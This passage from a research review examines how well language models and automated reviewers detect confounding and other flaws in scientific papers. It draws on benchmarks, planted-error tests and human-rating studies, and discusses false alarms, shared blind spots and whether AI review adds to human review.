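The agents clearly had trouble with confounding, but they did much worse when there were two separate causes, and they rarely recommended fixes for both. This may matter for criticism too, because a critic that stops after finding one plausible confounder could miss the others.

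The successful repairs may not have required much reasoning about confounding. Chen and colleagues also ran a simple procedure that ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tests the top few, and then looks for the best dose. It fixed 52.8% of all 540 systems, compared with 36.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. The procedure starts from the kind of misleading correlation that they warn about, then corrects it through experiments. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, which could carry only their own notes from one turn to the next, while the procedure kept all its data. With its full history available, GPT-6 Astra passed in 56% of systems, up from 41% in its first run.

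Explaining the problem was harder than fixing it. An adequate explanation had to identify which of the outcome's correlates were merely confounded, a signal of the hidden cause, and the direction of each useful control's effect. Across the twelve models, only 55% of working fixes came with such an explanation. A critic of an observational study usually can't run the experiment, so it can offer only an explanation.

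In the other part of the benchmark, the question specifies which effect or decision to investigate. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94% on the main set with its best setup. GPT-6 Astra, which was best at repairs, scored at most 77%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90% despite almost never repairing a system. An agent's ability to answer a causal question that someone else has framed is therefore a poor guide to how well it investigates on its own.

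This part doesn't reward abstention, and giving up scores zero. The closest it comes to doing so is a set of 12 questions with false premises. Claude Opus 5.5 got all 12 right with its best setup, and GPT-6 Astra got 10. But these worlds contain no hidden variables, so an agent never has to recognise that an unmeasured confounder has made an effect unidentifiable.

### A confounder that nobody mentioned

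In all of these benchmarks, someone has already identified every confounder that counts. CLadder's questions include the causal diagram. The simulated datasets contain only the confounders their designers included, a limit of any simulated test. In CausalDS, soil permeability is missing from the data, but the story describes it as unobserved, so the agent only has to work out what follows from its absence, without first noticing that it is missing.

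Using real data doesn't solve this. In CausalReasoningBenchmark, the correct controls come from published analyses and textbooks. The answer form gave GPT-5 nowhere to report a confounder that the original researchers never measured, and GPT-5 would have lost marks if it had rejected their strategy because of one.

Deduction and data analysis still matter to criticism, because a model that names a variable must also work out whether to adjust for it and whether the recorded variables are enough to remove the bias. Low scores on these benchmarks are therefore a good reason not to rely on a model's criticism. For example, Gemma 4 26B scored 3 out of 16, so it shouldn't be used to decide whether a study can support its conclusion.

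A critic that is skilled with data can also check whether a recorded variable is a likely confounder before reporting it, so people spend less time on false alarms. This works only if the data are available and the critic adjusts for the variable correctly.

The existing datasets could also test whether a model can identify a confounder that is missing from the data. A tester could delete the age column from the drug data, show the model the remaining 70% and 55% recovery rates, and ask what might explain the difference if the drug doesn't work. The model would have to suggest age based on background knowledge about doctors and patients. The tester would still have to decide how to score "severity of illness", which isn't in the simulation but would be just as good an answer about a real drug.

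## Can automated reviewers find flaws in the causal argument of a paper?

A published paper describes how the researchers chose their comparison group, what they adjusted for and which checks they ran, so a critic can examine more than it could with a table of data alone. A weakness in any of these can undermine the causal claim. In 2026 several teams tested automated reviewers on whole papers, mostly by planting flaws in them. The test most relevant to confounding involved ARGUS, a system that checks the assumptions one common type of policy study needs to identify a causal effect.

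### Eleven questions about a policy study

*Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGUS, which was built to audit difference-in-differences studies. These studies compare the change in an outcome where a policy began with the change where it didn't. The difference between the two changes is the policy's effect only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy, an assumption called parallel trends.

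Permanent differences between the groups cancel out in this comparison, so one province always having been richer than another isn't a problem in itself. Confounding comes from things that change differently in the two groups. If a province introduces a carbon price in the same year that its coal plants happen to close, its emissions will fall faster than its neighbour's even if the carbon price has no effect.

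ARGUS has a rubric of eleven questions about such a study:

- Were the groups on parallel trends before the policy?
- Did people or firms react before it began?
- Can the method cope with places adopting the policy at different times?
- Did the policy also affect the untreated places?
- Is the comparison group similar enough?
- Does the statistical model include the right variables?
- Are the standard errors right?
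- Is there a good reason for the period chosen?
- Did other policies begin at about the same time?
- Did the authors run placebo tests and other robustness checks?
- Did they measure the outcome consistently?

The question about other policies is the most direct one about confounding. For every question, the rubric also lists the evidence that a credible paper would report. ARGUS then handles each question separately, in three steps:

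1. A word search picks the four sections or captions with the most terms related to the question, such as "pre-trend" or "event study" for parallel trends.
2. GPT-4o labels each passage as highly relevant, partly relevant or irrelevant. If none is relevant, ARGUS abstains and records the risk as unknown.
3. Otherwise, GPT-4o reads the relevant passages and rates the risk as low if the evidence is sufficient, medium if it is partial, and high if it is missing or flawed.

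A high rating means the paper gives poor evidence for an assumption, but the assumption might still hold. A study with eleven low ratings might also still be confounded.

### One planted flaw at a time

To test ARGUS, Zhang and colleagues wrote a short made-up study of an environmental policy, with supporting evidence on all eleven questions. They then planted one flaw at a time, either by rewriting a passage to describe a bad design or by deleting the section with the evidence. In one rewritten passage, for example, outcomes began to change when the government announced the policy, before it took effect. They counted a flaw as caught if the rating on the matching question was medium or high.

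The detector got a perfect score on an early version of the test because the program that planted the flaws also added a sentence naming each one, using the same phrases the detector searched for. The team then rewrote the flaws in ordinary prose and added an automatic check that none of those phrases appeared in them.

These are the results from July 2026 with the rewritten flaws:

| Method | Calls to GPT-4o | Flaws caught |
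|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0 | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| ARGUS | Up to 22 | 8 of 11 (73%) |
| All questions in one call, with the full text | 1 | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| One call per question, with the full text | 11 | 11 of 11 (100%) |

Keyword search did badly because a flawed discussion of parallel trends uses much the same vocabulary as a sound one. ARGUS caught every flaw in a rewritten passage. It missed three flaws, all deleted sections, where the word search found nothing relevant and ARGUS abstained. GPT-4o, given the full text and asked one question at a time, caught every flaw, including another policy that began at the same time. None of the methods raised a false alarm on the sound version.

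Eleven flaws are far too few to rank the methods. The 95% interval for ARGUS runs from 43% to 90%, which includes the single call's score. When the team ran the same code in June, ARGUS caught all eleven flaws and the single call caught only five. They couldn't establish why the order reversed in July. GPT-4o was also an old model by then. The team repeated the July test on a version dated November 2024 and got the same detection rates.

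The test was also easier than real criticism, because the same people wrote the questions and the flaws. Every planted flaw matched one of the eleven questions, so the model always received a prompt about the right topic. Zhang and colleagues accept that the scores mainly measure the system's consistency with its own list of threats.

### Nine warnings about a sound study

The team also wrote a larger set of 33 flaws, three for each question, and ran ARGUS with other models in place of GPT-4o.

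| Model inside ARGUS | Flagged the planted flaw | Flagged the same question in the sound study |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 82% |

Claude Opus 4.8 warned about far more of the flawed assumptions than GPT-4o did (first column), but it warned about sound assumptions nearly as often as flawed ones (82% compared with 91%). All 33 comparisons used the same sound study, so the 82% reflects only that study's eleven assumptions, nine of which Claude rated as medium or high risk. If flawed and sound assumptions were equally common, about 53% of Claude's warnings would be correct (0.91 / (0.91 + 0.82)), compared with 89% of GPT-4o's.

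Claude may have been strict rather than wrong, because the imaginary study was short and a careful reader could fairly call some of its evidence partial. It described how the researchers had clustered their standard errors but not how many clusters there were, and even GPT-4o sometimes marked it down for that. A fairer test would count how often the rating rose from the sound version to the flawed one. Still, an author who gets nine warnings about a study with no planted flaw would have trouble noticing when one of them mattered.

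### ARGUS on published economics papers

Zhang and colleagues then ran ARGUS on 26 economics papers, including well-known studies of minimum wages and of abortion and crime. None of the 26 evaluated a carbon price, an emissions trading scheme or an emission standard, so ARGUS remains untested on the climate policies it was designed for.

ARGUS abstained on about 40% of the 286 assessments, mostly, it seems, because it searched poorly. For five of the papers, two people also rated all eleven questions. ARGUS abstained on 22 of those 55 assessments, and in 19 of the 22 both people had found relevant evidence. Some evidence is hard for ARGUS to find because it reads figure captions but not the figures.

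In a separate run on 25 of the papers, GPT-4o was given the full text and allowed to answer "unknown", but it did so in only one of 275 assessments. Nobody has rated most of these papers by hand, so it isn't clear whether its extra answers were good.

In the five-paper pilot, ARGUS gave a rating in 33 of 55 cases. Its rating was more severe than the human raters' in 25 of these and equally severe in the other eight. ARGUS rated 24 of the 33 as high risk, while the human raters rated only two of the 55 as high risk.

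Most of this severity came from the second step of the system. The system abstained when the search found nothing, but a full-length paper nearly always has some section that shares a few words with the question. GPT-4o labeled that section partly relevant, read it, failed to find the expected evidence and concluded that the paper didn't have any. In 20 of the 22 cases where the search found only partly relevant passages, the rating was high.

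When Zhang and colleagues lowered those 20 ratings to medium, the number of exact matches rose from 8 to 25 of 33. But the human raters had chosen medium so often that rating every assumption medium would have matched 26. The human ratings may also be too lenient. One rater was a student and the other was from a vocational college, and specialists in the method might have agreed with ARGUS more often.

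### A hundred errors in ten psychology papers

Unlike ARGUS, general review tools aren't given a list of things to check. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested several of them. With Claude's help, Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, ten in each. The errors came from a list of 62 types, covering statistics, measurement, causal inference and how far the results generalise. The models caught nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made the errors subtler, often by deleting text, such as the sentence in one paper explaining how the researchers had calculated their main outcome.

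These are some of the results:

| System | Tested in 2026 | Errors caught, out of 100 | Comments made |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | June | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | June | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink (commercial tool) | June | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | June | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial tool) | June | 30 | 125 |

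All the systems together found 93 errors. Running the same model three times added nothing, so the gain came from different systems finding different errors.

The best score is well above the 30% or so that human reviewers scored in the BMJ's experiments, but the papers, the errors and the number of comments were different. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper, and few human reviewers would make that many. Litvak didn't check how many of the other comments were false alarms. Some were probably right, since the original papers had weaknesses of their own.

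The systems that made more comments generally caught more errors. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning caught 19 more than Claude Opus 4.8 but made 285 more comments, or 15 for each extra error. The eleven systems on Litvak's leaderboard made 3,641 comments in total, so an author who pooled them to catch nearly all of the 93 errors would have about 364 comments to read per paper, less any duplicates.

Litvak gives no separate score for causal inference, but reports that Refine.ink was among the weakest systems on it, though it was among the best on study design, statistical errors and internal consistency. The planted errors and the models' reviews are public, so other researchers could calculate the causal inference scores. But the list of error types was for experimental psychology, where researchers often assign the exposure themselves, so a system that scored well on causal inference might still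 not be good at finding confounding in observational studies.

There is also some doubt about the errors themselves, because Litvak spot-checked them but didn't verify all 100 by hand. A language model decided which comments matched which errors.

Naturally occurring errors may be harder to find than planted ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, from 2025, tested models on 91 errors in 83 published papers, all serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. No model then available scored above about 21%. Those models were older than Litvak's, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from the kind of error.

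### Which errors do models catch?

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics, and scored the results by type of error. The best system was OpenAIReview, an open-source tool that has a model check a paper one passage at a time against a running summary of what came before. With GPT-5.5, it caught 72% of the errors in a set of 24 papers, compared with 60% for GPT-5.5 alone with a single prompt.

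| Type of planted error | Example | GPT-5.5 alone | GPT-5.5 with OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Reporting only the most favourable run | 67% | 85% |
| False claim | Dropping a condition that a theorem needs | 67% | 83% |
| Reasoning | A circular proof | 60% | 70% |
| Surface | A plus sign changed to a minus | 46% | 47% |

In econometrics, the field where causal claims from observational data are most common, the best system caught 92%, though from only three papers.

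These figures may be less encouraging for causal criticism than they look. The experimental category includes reversed causality, but in the example Nguyen and colleagues give, a sentence was changed to state that lower variance in an estimate causes a larger sample. Anyone who knows what a sample is can spot that mistake without knowing the study's subject.

The benchmark's design excludes errors like unmeasured confounders. One model wrote the errors and had to explain how a careful reader could verify each one from the paper alone. A second model then kept only the errors that contradicted something else in the paper or were evidently bad method. The scoring has the same limit, because a comment counted only if it quoted the altered passage, and there is no passage to quote for a variable the researchers never recorded.

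In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers, and also ran each reviewer on clean copies to measure false alarms. The papers appeared in April and July 2026, after the models' training data ended. They compared ordinary models with their own system, Skepthical, which runs code to check numbers and retrieves cited papers. The table gives the share of errors caught by Skepthical and by GPT-5.5 with a long, detailed prompt.

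| Type of error | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, machine learning | Skepthical, astrophysics | Skepthical, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 80% | 91% | 80% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 91% | 74% | 78% |
| General | 73% | 84% | 82% | 84% |
| Citations | 18% | 58% | 47% | 53% |

The general errors ranged from typos to an abstract that contradicted the results. Zubeldia and colleagues deliberately excluded missing controls from the errors because, they said, such criticisms usually have no clear right answer.

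Most of the systems had false-alarm rates below 10%, and Skepthical's were 3% and 4%. These rates are much lower than one would expect from Claude's nine warnings about a sound study, but the two tests counted different things. Zubeldia and colleagues had a model discard comments on the clean papers that were tentative or open to interpretation, then counted a remaining comment as false only if it was clearly false. The model would probably have discarded a remark that confounding might remain, so the low rates apply to definite claims about checkable facts.

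The prompt made a large difference. When Zubeldia and colleagues replaced a one-sentence request for a referee report with 978 lines of instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate in astrophysics rose from 12% to 37% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 37% to 53%. GPT-5.5's rate barely changed in astrophysics but rose 17 points on the machine-learning papers. Someone who asks a chatbot to "review this paper" may therefore get a much worse review than the model could produce.

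### A deleted safeguard and an unmeasured confounder

The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions. In one case, Litvak removed a paper's preregistration statement and its assurance that it reported every measure, manipulation and exclusion. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the best one.

Even if models are bad at noticing what is missing from a paper, they may not be bad at noticing missing confounders, because the two tasks need different knowledge.

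Suppose a study of coffee and lung cancer doesn't list the variables it adjusted for. Every observational study should have such a list, so a reader with a checklist can spot the gap without knowing anything about coffee or cancer. Now suppose the study does include the list, but it contains only age, sex and income because nobody asked the participants whether they smoked. The paper is a complete and accurate account of what the researchers did. To see the problem, the reader has to know that coffee drinkers are more likely to smoke and that smoking causes lung cancer, and the paper may not mention either fact.

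Models can be good at noticing deleted safeguards when asked about them. By default, ARGUS caught only five of the eleven deleted sections in the larger set of flaws. When Zhang and colleagues turned off the relevance filter, so that GPT-4o had to give a rating on every question, it caught all eleven. A prompt about preregistration might also have helped with some of Litvak's seven errors, but nobody seems to have tried it.

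A checklist can't do the same for an unmeasured confounder. "Did the study record smoking?" is a good question about coffee and lung cancer, but someone has to think of smoking before asking it. A checklist that covers every topic can only include a general question, such as which common causes of the exposure and outcome are missing. To answer it, the reviewer still has to name the confounders. On that task, GPT-5.4 found most of the variables that experts had chosen but also accepted about half of those they had left out.

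The citation errors in Zubeldia and colleagues' test give a rough idea of how well a critic does when it needs outside knowledge. To notice that an author has misreported another paper's result, the critic usually has to know what that paper found. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 caught 18% of these errors but at least 73% of every other kind. It did much better on citation errors in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues think this is partly because models know that literature better, and partly because general knowledge of the field was enough to catch more of the errors.

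Models may likewise be more likely to spot a missing confounder in a heavily studied field such as heart disease than in an obscure one. This is only an analogy, because a critic can settle whether a citation is wrong by looking up a document, but a confounder may not have been written about at all.

Looking up cited papers helped when the system required it. Skepthical always retrieves them, and it caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent running Claude Opus 4.7, was free to download papers but never did, and it caught at most 27%. A critic of observational studies could likewise be required to search for known causes of the exposure and the outcome before commenting. That would help it find confounders that someone has already studied.

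A tester could check directly whether an automated reviewer has outside knowledge by deleting smoking from a study of coffee and lung cancer and rerunning the analysis without it, so that the altered paper is consistent. Nguyen and colleagues' filter would reject this error because nothing in the paper contradicts it.

### Do models agree with human risk-of-bias ratings?

Researchers can also give a model a standard form for rating risk of bias and compare its ratings with human ones. Two studies from 2026 did this, but only for randomised trials, so they don't show how well models judge confounding.

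*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok 3 between March and May 2025 on 200 trials. The models' agreement with published human ratings, measured as kappa, ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 on the older of two standard risk-of-bias forms and from 0.06 to 0.13 on the newer one, RoB 2.

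Those RoB 2 figures are very low, but Nyrhi and colleagues note that agreement among trained human reviewers is typically only 0.15 to 0.20. A model can't agree closely with such an inconsistent standard. The models weren't very consistent either. When the researchers repeated the RoB 2 ratings in a new session, each model's kappa with its own earlier answers was between 0.34 and 0.52.

The models' ratings were also harsher than the published ones, as ARGUS's had been. Human reviewers agreed with only 38% of ChatGPT o3's high-risk ratings on RoB 2. Part of the problem was again a failure to look things up. One section of the form requires the trial's protocol, and all four models failed to retrieve publicly available protocols, even after identifying the correct registration numbers. But replacing the models' ratings for that section with the human ones barely improved agreement on the overall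 rating.

*Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models* (Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues, 2026) reported much higher agreement on nine trials, using a simpler form called ROBUST-RCT. In May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview's agreement with the consensus of three medical students was 0.69, and the other three models scored between 0.46 and 0.65.

Most of the difference between the two studies may come from the statistic. Vidor and colleagues used AC2, which gives partial credit for near misses and isn't lowered when most ratings are the same. Nyrhi and colleagues calculated both kappa and AC2, and for the same Gemini Flash 2.0 ratings on RoB 2, kappa was 0.13 and AC2 was 0.45. The simpler form may have helped too, since the three students had a kappa of 0.49 before they discussed their answers.

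A test on observational studies could use ROBINS-I, a form on which reviewers list the important confounders before they rate anything. The test would need to compare the model's list with the reviewers' list, as well as the model's final rating with theirs.

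## What does a model critic add to human review?

A journal editor needs to know whether a model critic raises good points that the reviewers missed, and whether reviewers do better work with its help. High agreement with human ratings wouldn't make the model useful, because a model that agreed perfectly would only repeat what the reviewers had already written.

### Forty-five scientists rate 2,960 criticisms

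*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews one criticism at a time. It used 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals for which both the submitted manuscript and the human reviewers' reports were public. In December 2025, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the same manuscripts. The models could open supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web, except for sites where they might have found the published paper or its reviews.

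Forty-five scientists who knew the papers' subjects then spent 469 hours rating the criticisms. A criticism passed all three tests if it was correct, highly significant and well supported by evidence. For each paper, the scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92% | 48% |
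| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79% | 36% |

The models made more incorrect points than the top-rated human, but a larger share of their correct points mattered. GPT-5.2's lead over that human on this share was about 12 percentage points (interval 3 to 20). The other two models' leads could be due to chance.

These percentages probably flatter the models. Kim and colleagues told them to list at most five problems and to leave out minor ones, while the human reviewers wrote as much as they liked, including small queries and typos. Kim and colleagues call the limit a stricter bar for the models, but anyone's average would rise if they submitted only their five best points. In total, the top-rated humans earned 544 full passes and GPT-5.2 earned 259, so the best human still gave the author about twice as many good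 points. (The human also made over three times as many points that fell short.)

The scientists' overall verdicts fit those totals better than they fit the percentages. They judged GPT-5.2's review to be at least as good as the best human review in 49% of cases. Each of the other models met that standard in less than a third of cases.

The scientists also knew which reviews came from models, and this could have biased them in either direction. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct but only 60% on how significant it was, and significance was where the models gained most.

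### Points that no human had raised

About 26% of the models' points (interval 16% to 35%) matched nothing in the human reports on the same paper. The scientists rated 82% of these new points correct, and 48% of the new points passed all three tests. So roughly 12% of the models' points were new and passed all three tests (0.26 × 0.48). The models averaged 4.2 points per review, so they made about one such point for every two reviews.

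Another human reviewer would probably have added more than the model critic did. Only about a quarter of one human reviewer's points appeared in another's report on the same paper, and humans wrote longer reports than the model.

The three models together raised 59% of the human criticisms that had passed every test, so an author who received only the AI reviews would have missed the other 41%. The five-point limit accounts for some of that loss.

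### Confounding in the scientists' comments

Fourteen of the papers were in the health sciences, including five on medical research, four on neurology and three on risk factors. They are the closest in the sample to the hormone and alcohol studies discussed earlier. But the main results pool all 82 papers, and the ratings don't separate confounding from other topics. The best evidence on confounding is in the scientists' written comments, some of which credit a model with a causal point that other reviewers had missed:

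- In a study of circadian rhythms, Claude warned that ongoing therapeutic stimulation could confound the detection of the rhythms. The human review had considered only problems with the data analysis.
- In a study that gave a drug to one eye and used the other eye as the control, GPT-5.2 objected that the drug might have affected both.
- In an ecology paper, Gemini noticed that the amount of habitat and its fragmentation were correlated, and suggested a sensitivity analysis.

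Other model comments were weaker. Claude faulted one study for lacking recordings from inside the brains of healthy controls, and the scientist replied that no ethics committee would allow them. Gemini alleged reverse causality in another paper, but its only support was quotations from the paper with Gemini's own interpretation added. The cases in this section show that a model can raise a confounder that human reviewers missed, but not how often that happens.

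The most common complaint about the models' criticisms, made in 54 comments, was that they faulted things a field accepts. One criticism was that an ecological model explained at most 36% of the variation in biodiversity, but the scientist who commented on it thought 36% was impressive. Another 46 comments described demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

Judging criticisms by specialists' ratings may be too lenient on the field when it comes to confounding. For example, hardly any of the alcohol studies adjusted for drinking history. A specialist used to such studies might call it harsh to object to the omission, but the objection would be valid. Outsiders sometimes have an advantage because they don't know what a field normally does, but specialists' ratings can't identify those cases.

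Another 37 comments were about models wrongly reporting that something was missing from a paper. Claude criticized a study of air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, but the paper described the correction and gave its equation. The equivalent for confounding would be telling authors to adjust for smoking when they already had. Authors can quickly refute such a false alarm, but an editor who hasn't read the methods closely might believe it.

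### The AI replication games

Kim and colleagues compared people with models but didn't test people using models. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that did, with 288 researchers in 103 teams. The experiment ran over seven events in 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results of a published social science study from the original data and code, find coding errors, and propose and run two robustness checks (extra analyses that test whether a result holds up).

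Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT however they liked. In a third group, ChatGPT led, and the researchers were not supposed to read the article, code or data themselves.

| | Humans only | With ChatGPT | ChatGPT leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major coding errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor coding errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
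| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Teams assisted by ChatGPT had no measurable advantage over unassisted teams, and they found fewer major errors. Adjusted for differences between teams and events, the gap was about one major error per team (interval 0.3 to 1.7).

That is fairly good evidence of harm, but much of the gap may come from the human-only teams that used the statistics program Stata, who found far more major errors than any other group. Assisted teams also missed a share of the already known errors that was only 4 percentage points higher than for human-only teams, a difference that could easily be chance. All the groups did badly here, missing 85% of the known errors on average.

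The 37% figure is almost certainly out of date. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the last event took place in November 2024, and Brodeur and colleagues call the figure a lower bound on what AI can do alone. The results for assisted teams may stay accurate for longer, since they depend partly on how people behave when they have help.

The errors were also in code. A program might merge two datasets incorrectly or use different control variables from those the article lists. Fixing such a mistake can improve a study's adjustment for confounding, but code that does exactly what the article describes can still leave out a confounder that nobody recorded.

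The robustness checks come closest to a test of confounding. A good check had to be clear, feasible, new, and relevant to whether the study's strategy was valid, so re-estimating an effect with an additional control variable could qualify. But all human-only and ChatGPT-assisted teams proposed at least one good check, so ChatGPT could not improve the result on that measure. The scores also don't distinguish checks on confounding from other kinds.

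### Feedback to reviewers at ICLR

A model can also comment on a review before the author sees it. Thakkar and colleagues tested this at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, in a randomised trial that covered more than 20,000 reviews. An AI agent gave reviewers feedback on how to make their comments more specific and easier to act on. According to Kim and colleagues, the trial showed that such feedback can make reviews more informative.

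This is an effect on reviews and doesn't show that the papers improved. More specific criticism can still be wrong, and some of the added information may just be length. Still, the approach suits confounding well. A reviewer who writes that "unmeasured confounding may remain" needs to be asked which variable they mean and in which direction it would push the result. A trial could count how many reviewers then name a plausible confounder, which is a much narrower goal than making comments more specific.

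### Journals and conferences that already use AI

AI reviewers have been deployed faster than they have been evaluated. The AI conference AAAI-26 gave all 22,977 of its main-track submissions an AI review. In surveys, authors and programme committee members said the reviews were useful, and they preferred them to human reviews on some points, such as technical accuracy. These answers are some evidence that the reviews catch real mistakes, because an author can often recognise a mistake once a reviewer points it out. They are weaker evidence about missed confounders, because an author who has overlooked a confounder can't tell that the review overlooked it too.

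The medical journal *NEJM AI* combines human and AI review in its "Fast Track" process. This example is more relevant to confounding than a computer science conference, since medical journals publish many observational studies. Kim and colleagues mention it only as an example of AI review in use, which isn't evidence that it has improved any papers.

Litvak reports that the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have announced a partnership to add Refine.ink's assessments to their journals' submission process. Economists often use observational data, and causal inference was one of Refine's weakest areas in Litvak's test. However, Refine may do better on economics than on psychology, or may have improved since the test. The announcement contains no evidence either way about the quality of published papers.

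Acceptance decisions would be a poor measure of whether a model critic improves human review. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and each time one committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. There is also some evidence that AI makes human reviewers more lenient. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Russo and colleagues whose title states that widespread AI-assisted reviews "boost paper scores and acceptance rates".

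Comparing a model critic with purely human review is also getting harder. In a survey of more than 1,600 researchers in 111 countries, over half of the reviewers said they had used AI tools while reviewing, often without clear guidance and sometimes against the rules.

### Cheap to write, expensive to check

Low cost is the clearest argument for a model critic. In Litvak's test, a review by GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper, and one by Refine about $50. By comparison, Brodeur and colleagues cite an estimate that merely reproducing one study costs about $365 at leading economics journals. A journal could afford an AI review of every submission, including the many that no statistician will read.

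But someone has to check the critic's comments. The scientists in Kim's study made 3,868 ratings, including second opinions, in 469 hours, or about seven minutes each. At that rate, checking the 51 comments per paper that GPT-5.5 made in Litvak's test would take about six hours. Settling whether a result is confounded can take much longer.

A model critic can make more comments without lowering the share that are good. Kim and colleagues built an automated benchmark, graded by a model, from 78 of their papers. When they raised GPT-5.4's limit from five comments to fifteen, it made about seven per paper instead of four. It then made 42% of the best human points, up from 27%, and about 95% of its own comments still passed.

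That 95% is hard to believe, though. The same automated grader passed 89% of GPT-5.2's comments, whereas the scientists passed only 60% of GPT-5.2's comments on nearly the same papers. The grader seems much more lenient than the scientists, at least towards some models, so the benchmark may understate the number of false alarms.

### Do people rely on the models too much?

Teams with ChatGPT found fewer major errors than teams without it, possibly because they relied on it too much. A researcher who has asked ChatGPT to look for mistakes may read the code less carefully. Brodeur and colleagues cite earlier research in which people working with AI did worse than AI alone, partly because they trusted the AI too much or too little.

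The study's data don't settle whether over-reliance on ChatGPT caused teams to miss errors. If it did, the teams that used ChatGPT most should have found the fewest errors. Lighter users found fewer than heavier users, though the difference could be due to chance. The comparison may also be confounded, because teams chose how much to use ChatGPT, and more motivated teams might both send more prompts and find more errors.

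People can also misjudge how much a model helps. The assisted teams that reproduced their results took 93 minutes on average, compared with 82 for the human-only teams, though the difference could be due to chance. In focus groups the following year, members of assisted teams said that ChatGPT had sped up their work.

Some of the scientists in Kim's study relied on models too. One rated several criticisms of a paper's code by asking Claude whether they were right, and wrote about one of them, "I didn't manually go through the code". That may have been a sensible use of limited time, but it means some criticisms counted as correct because a second model agreed with the first.

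### When several models miss the same thing

A second model is a good check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Kim and colleagues paired every point in one review with every point in another review of the same paper. Two different models made the same criticism in 21% of pairs, compared with 3% for two humans.

The sevenfold gap exaggerates the difference because short lists of major problems produce fewer possible pairs. At typical review lengths, 21% means nearly four matching pairs between two AI reviews of about four points each, while 3% means about three matching pairs between two human reviews of about nine points each. The difference is roughly threefold per point. The human figure is also uncertain, with an interval from 0% to 8%, because a model identified the matches and its errors matter most when true matches are rare.

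A criticism can be good even when several models repeat it. One paper added deaths from extreme temperatures to deaths from Covid-19, assuming the two were independent once Covid deaths had been removed from the temperature data. All three models produced the objection that the pandemic could still have changed how many people died from heat or cold, for example by straining hospitals. This is a strong criticism, but an editor would learn little more from receiving it three times than from receiving it once, and shouldn't treat the agreement as three independent opinions.

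Litvak's results are more favourable to combining models. The general-purpose models together caught 91 of the 100 planted errors, 20 more than the best one alone, and the two commercial tools added only two more.

Even so, the systems tended to miss the same errors. Their individual miss rates ranged from 0.29 to 0.70. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been the product of those rates, about 0.00015, and they should have caught all 100 errors between them. Instead, all eleven missed the same seven, so an editor shouldn't expect a twelfth system to find those.

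For confounding, shared blind spots could be worse than these figures suggest, because models trained on much the same literature will tend to miss the same unpublished confounders. Nobody has measured this directly. A human reviewer who has worked in the clinic where the patients were treated may know of a confounder that is absent from every model's training data.

### A trial that measures confounding

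None of these trials measured whether AI help makes people better at scrutinising confounding. The replication games scored code and robustness checks, and the ICLR trial measured how informative reviews were. Kim's study included criticisms of confounding but had no independent list of the papers' real confounders, so a confounder that all the human reviewers and all three models missed would not have affected anyone's score.

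Researchers could measure what a model critic adds to human review by extending the two-version experiment described earlier, in which only half the reviewers see a study that adjusts for smoking. They would also give a model's comments to a random half of each group.

Measuring whether a model critic helps reviewers requires two versions of the same study, one that adjusts for smoking and one that does not. Suppose that, without the model, 70% of reviewers complain about smoking when the adjustment is missing and 25% complain when it is present. With the model, the figures rise to 85% and 40%. Recall has improved by 15 points, but the gap between the two versions is still 45 points, so the model has made reviewers more suspicious without making them better at telling the sound study from the confounded one.
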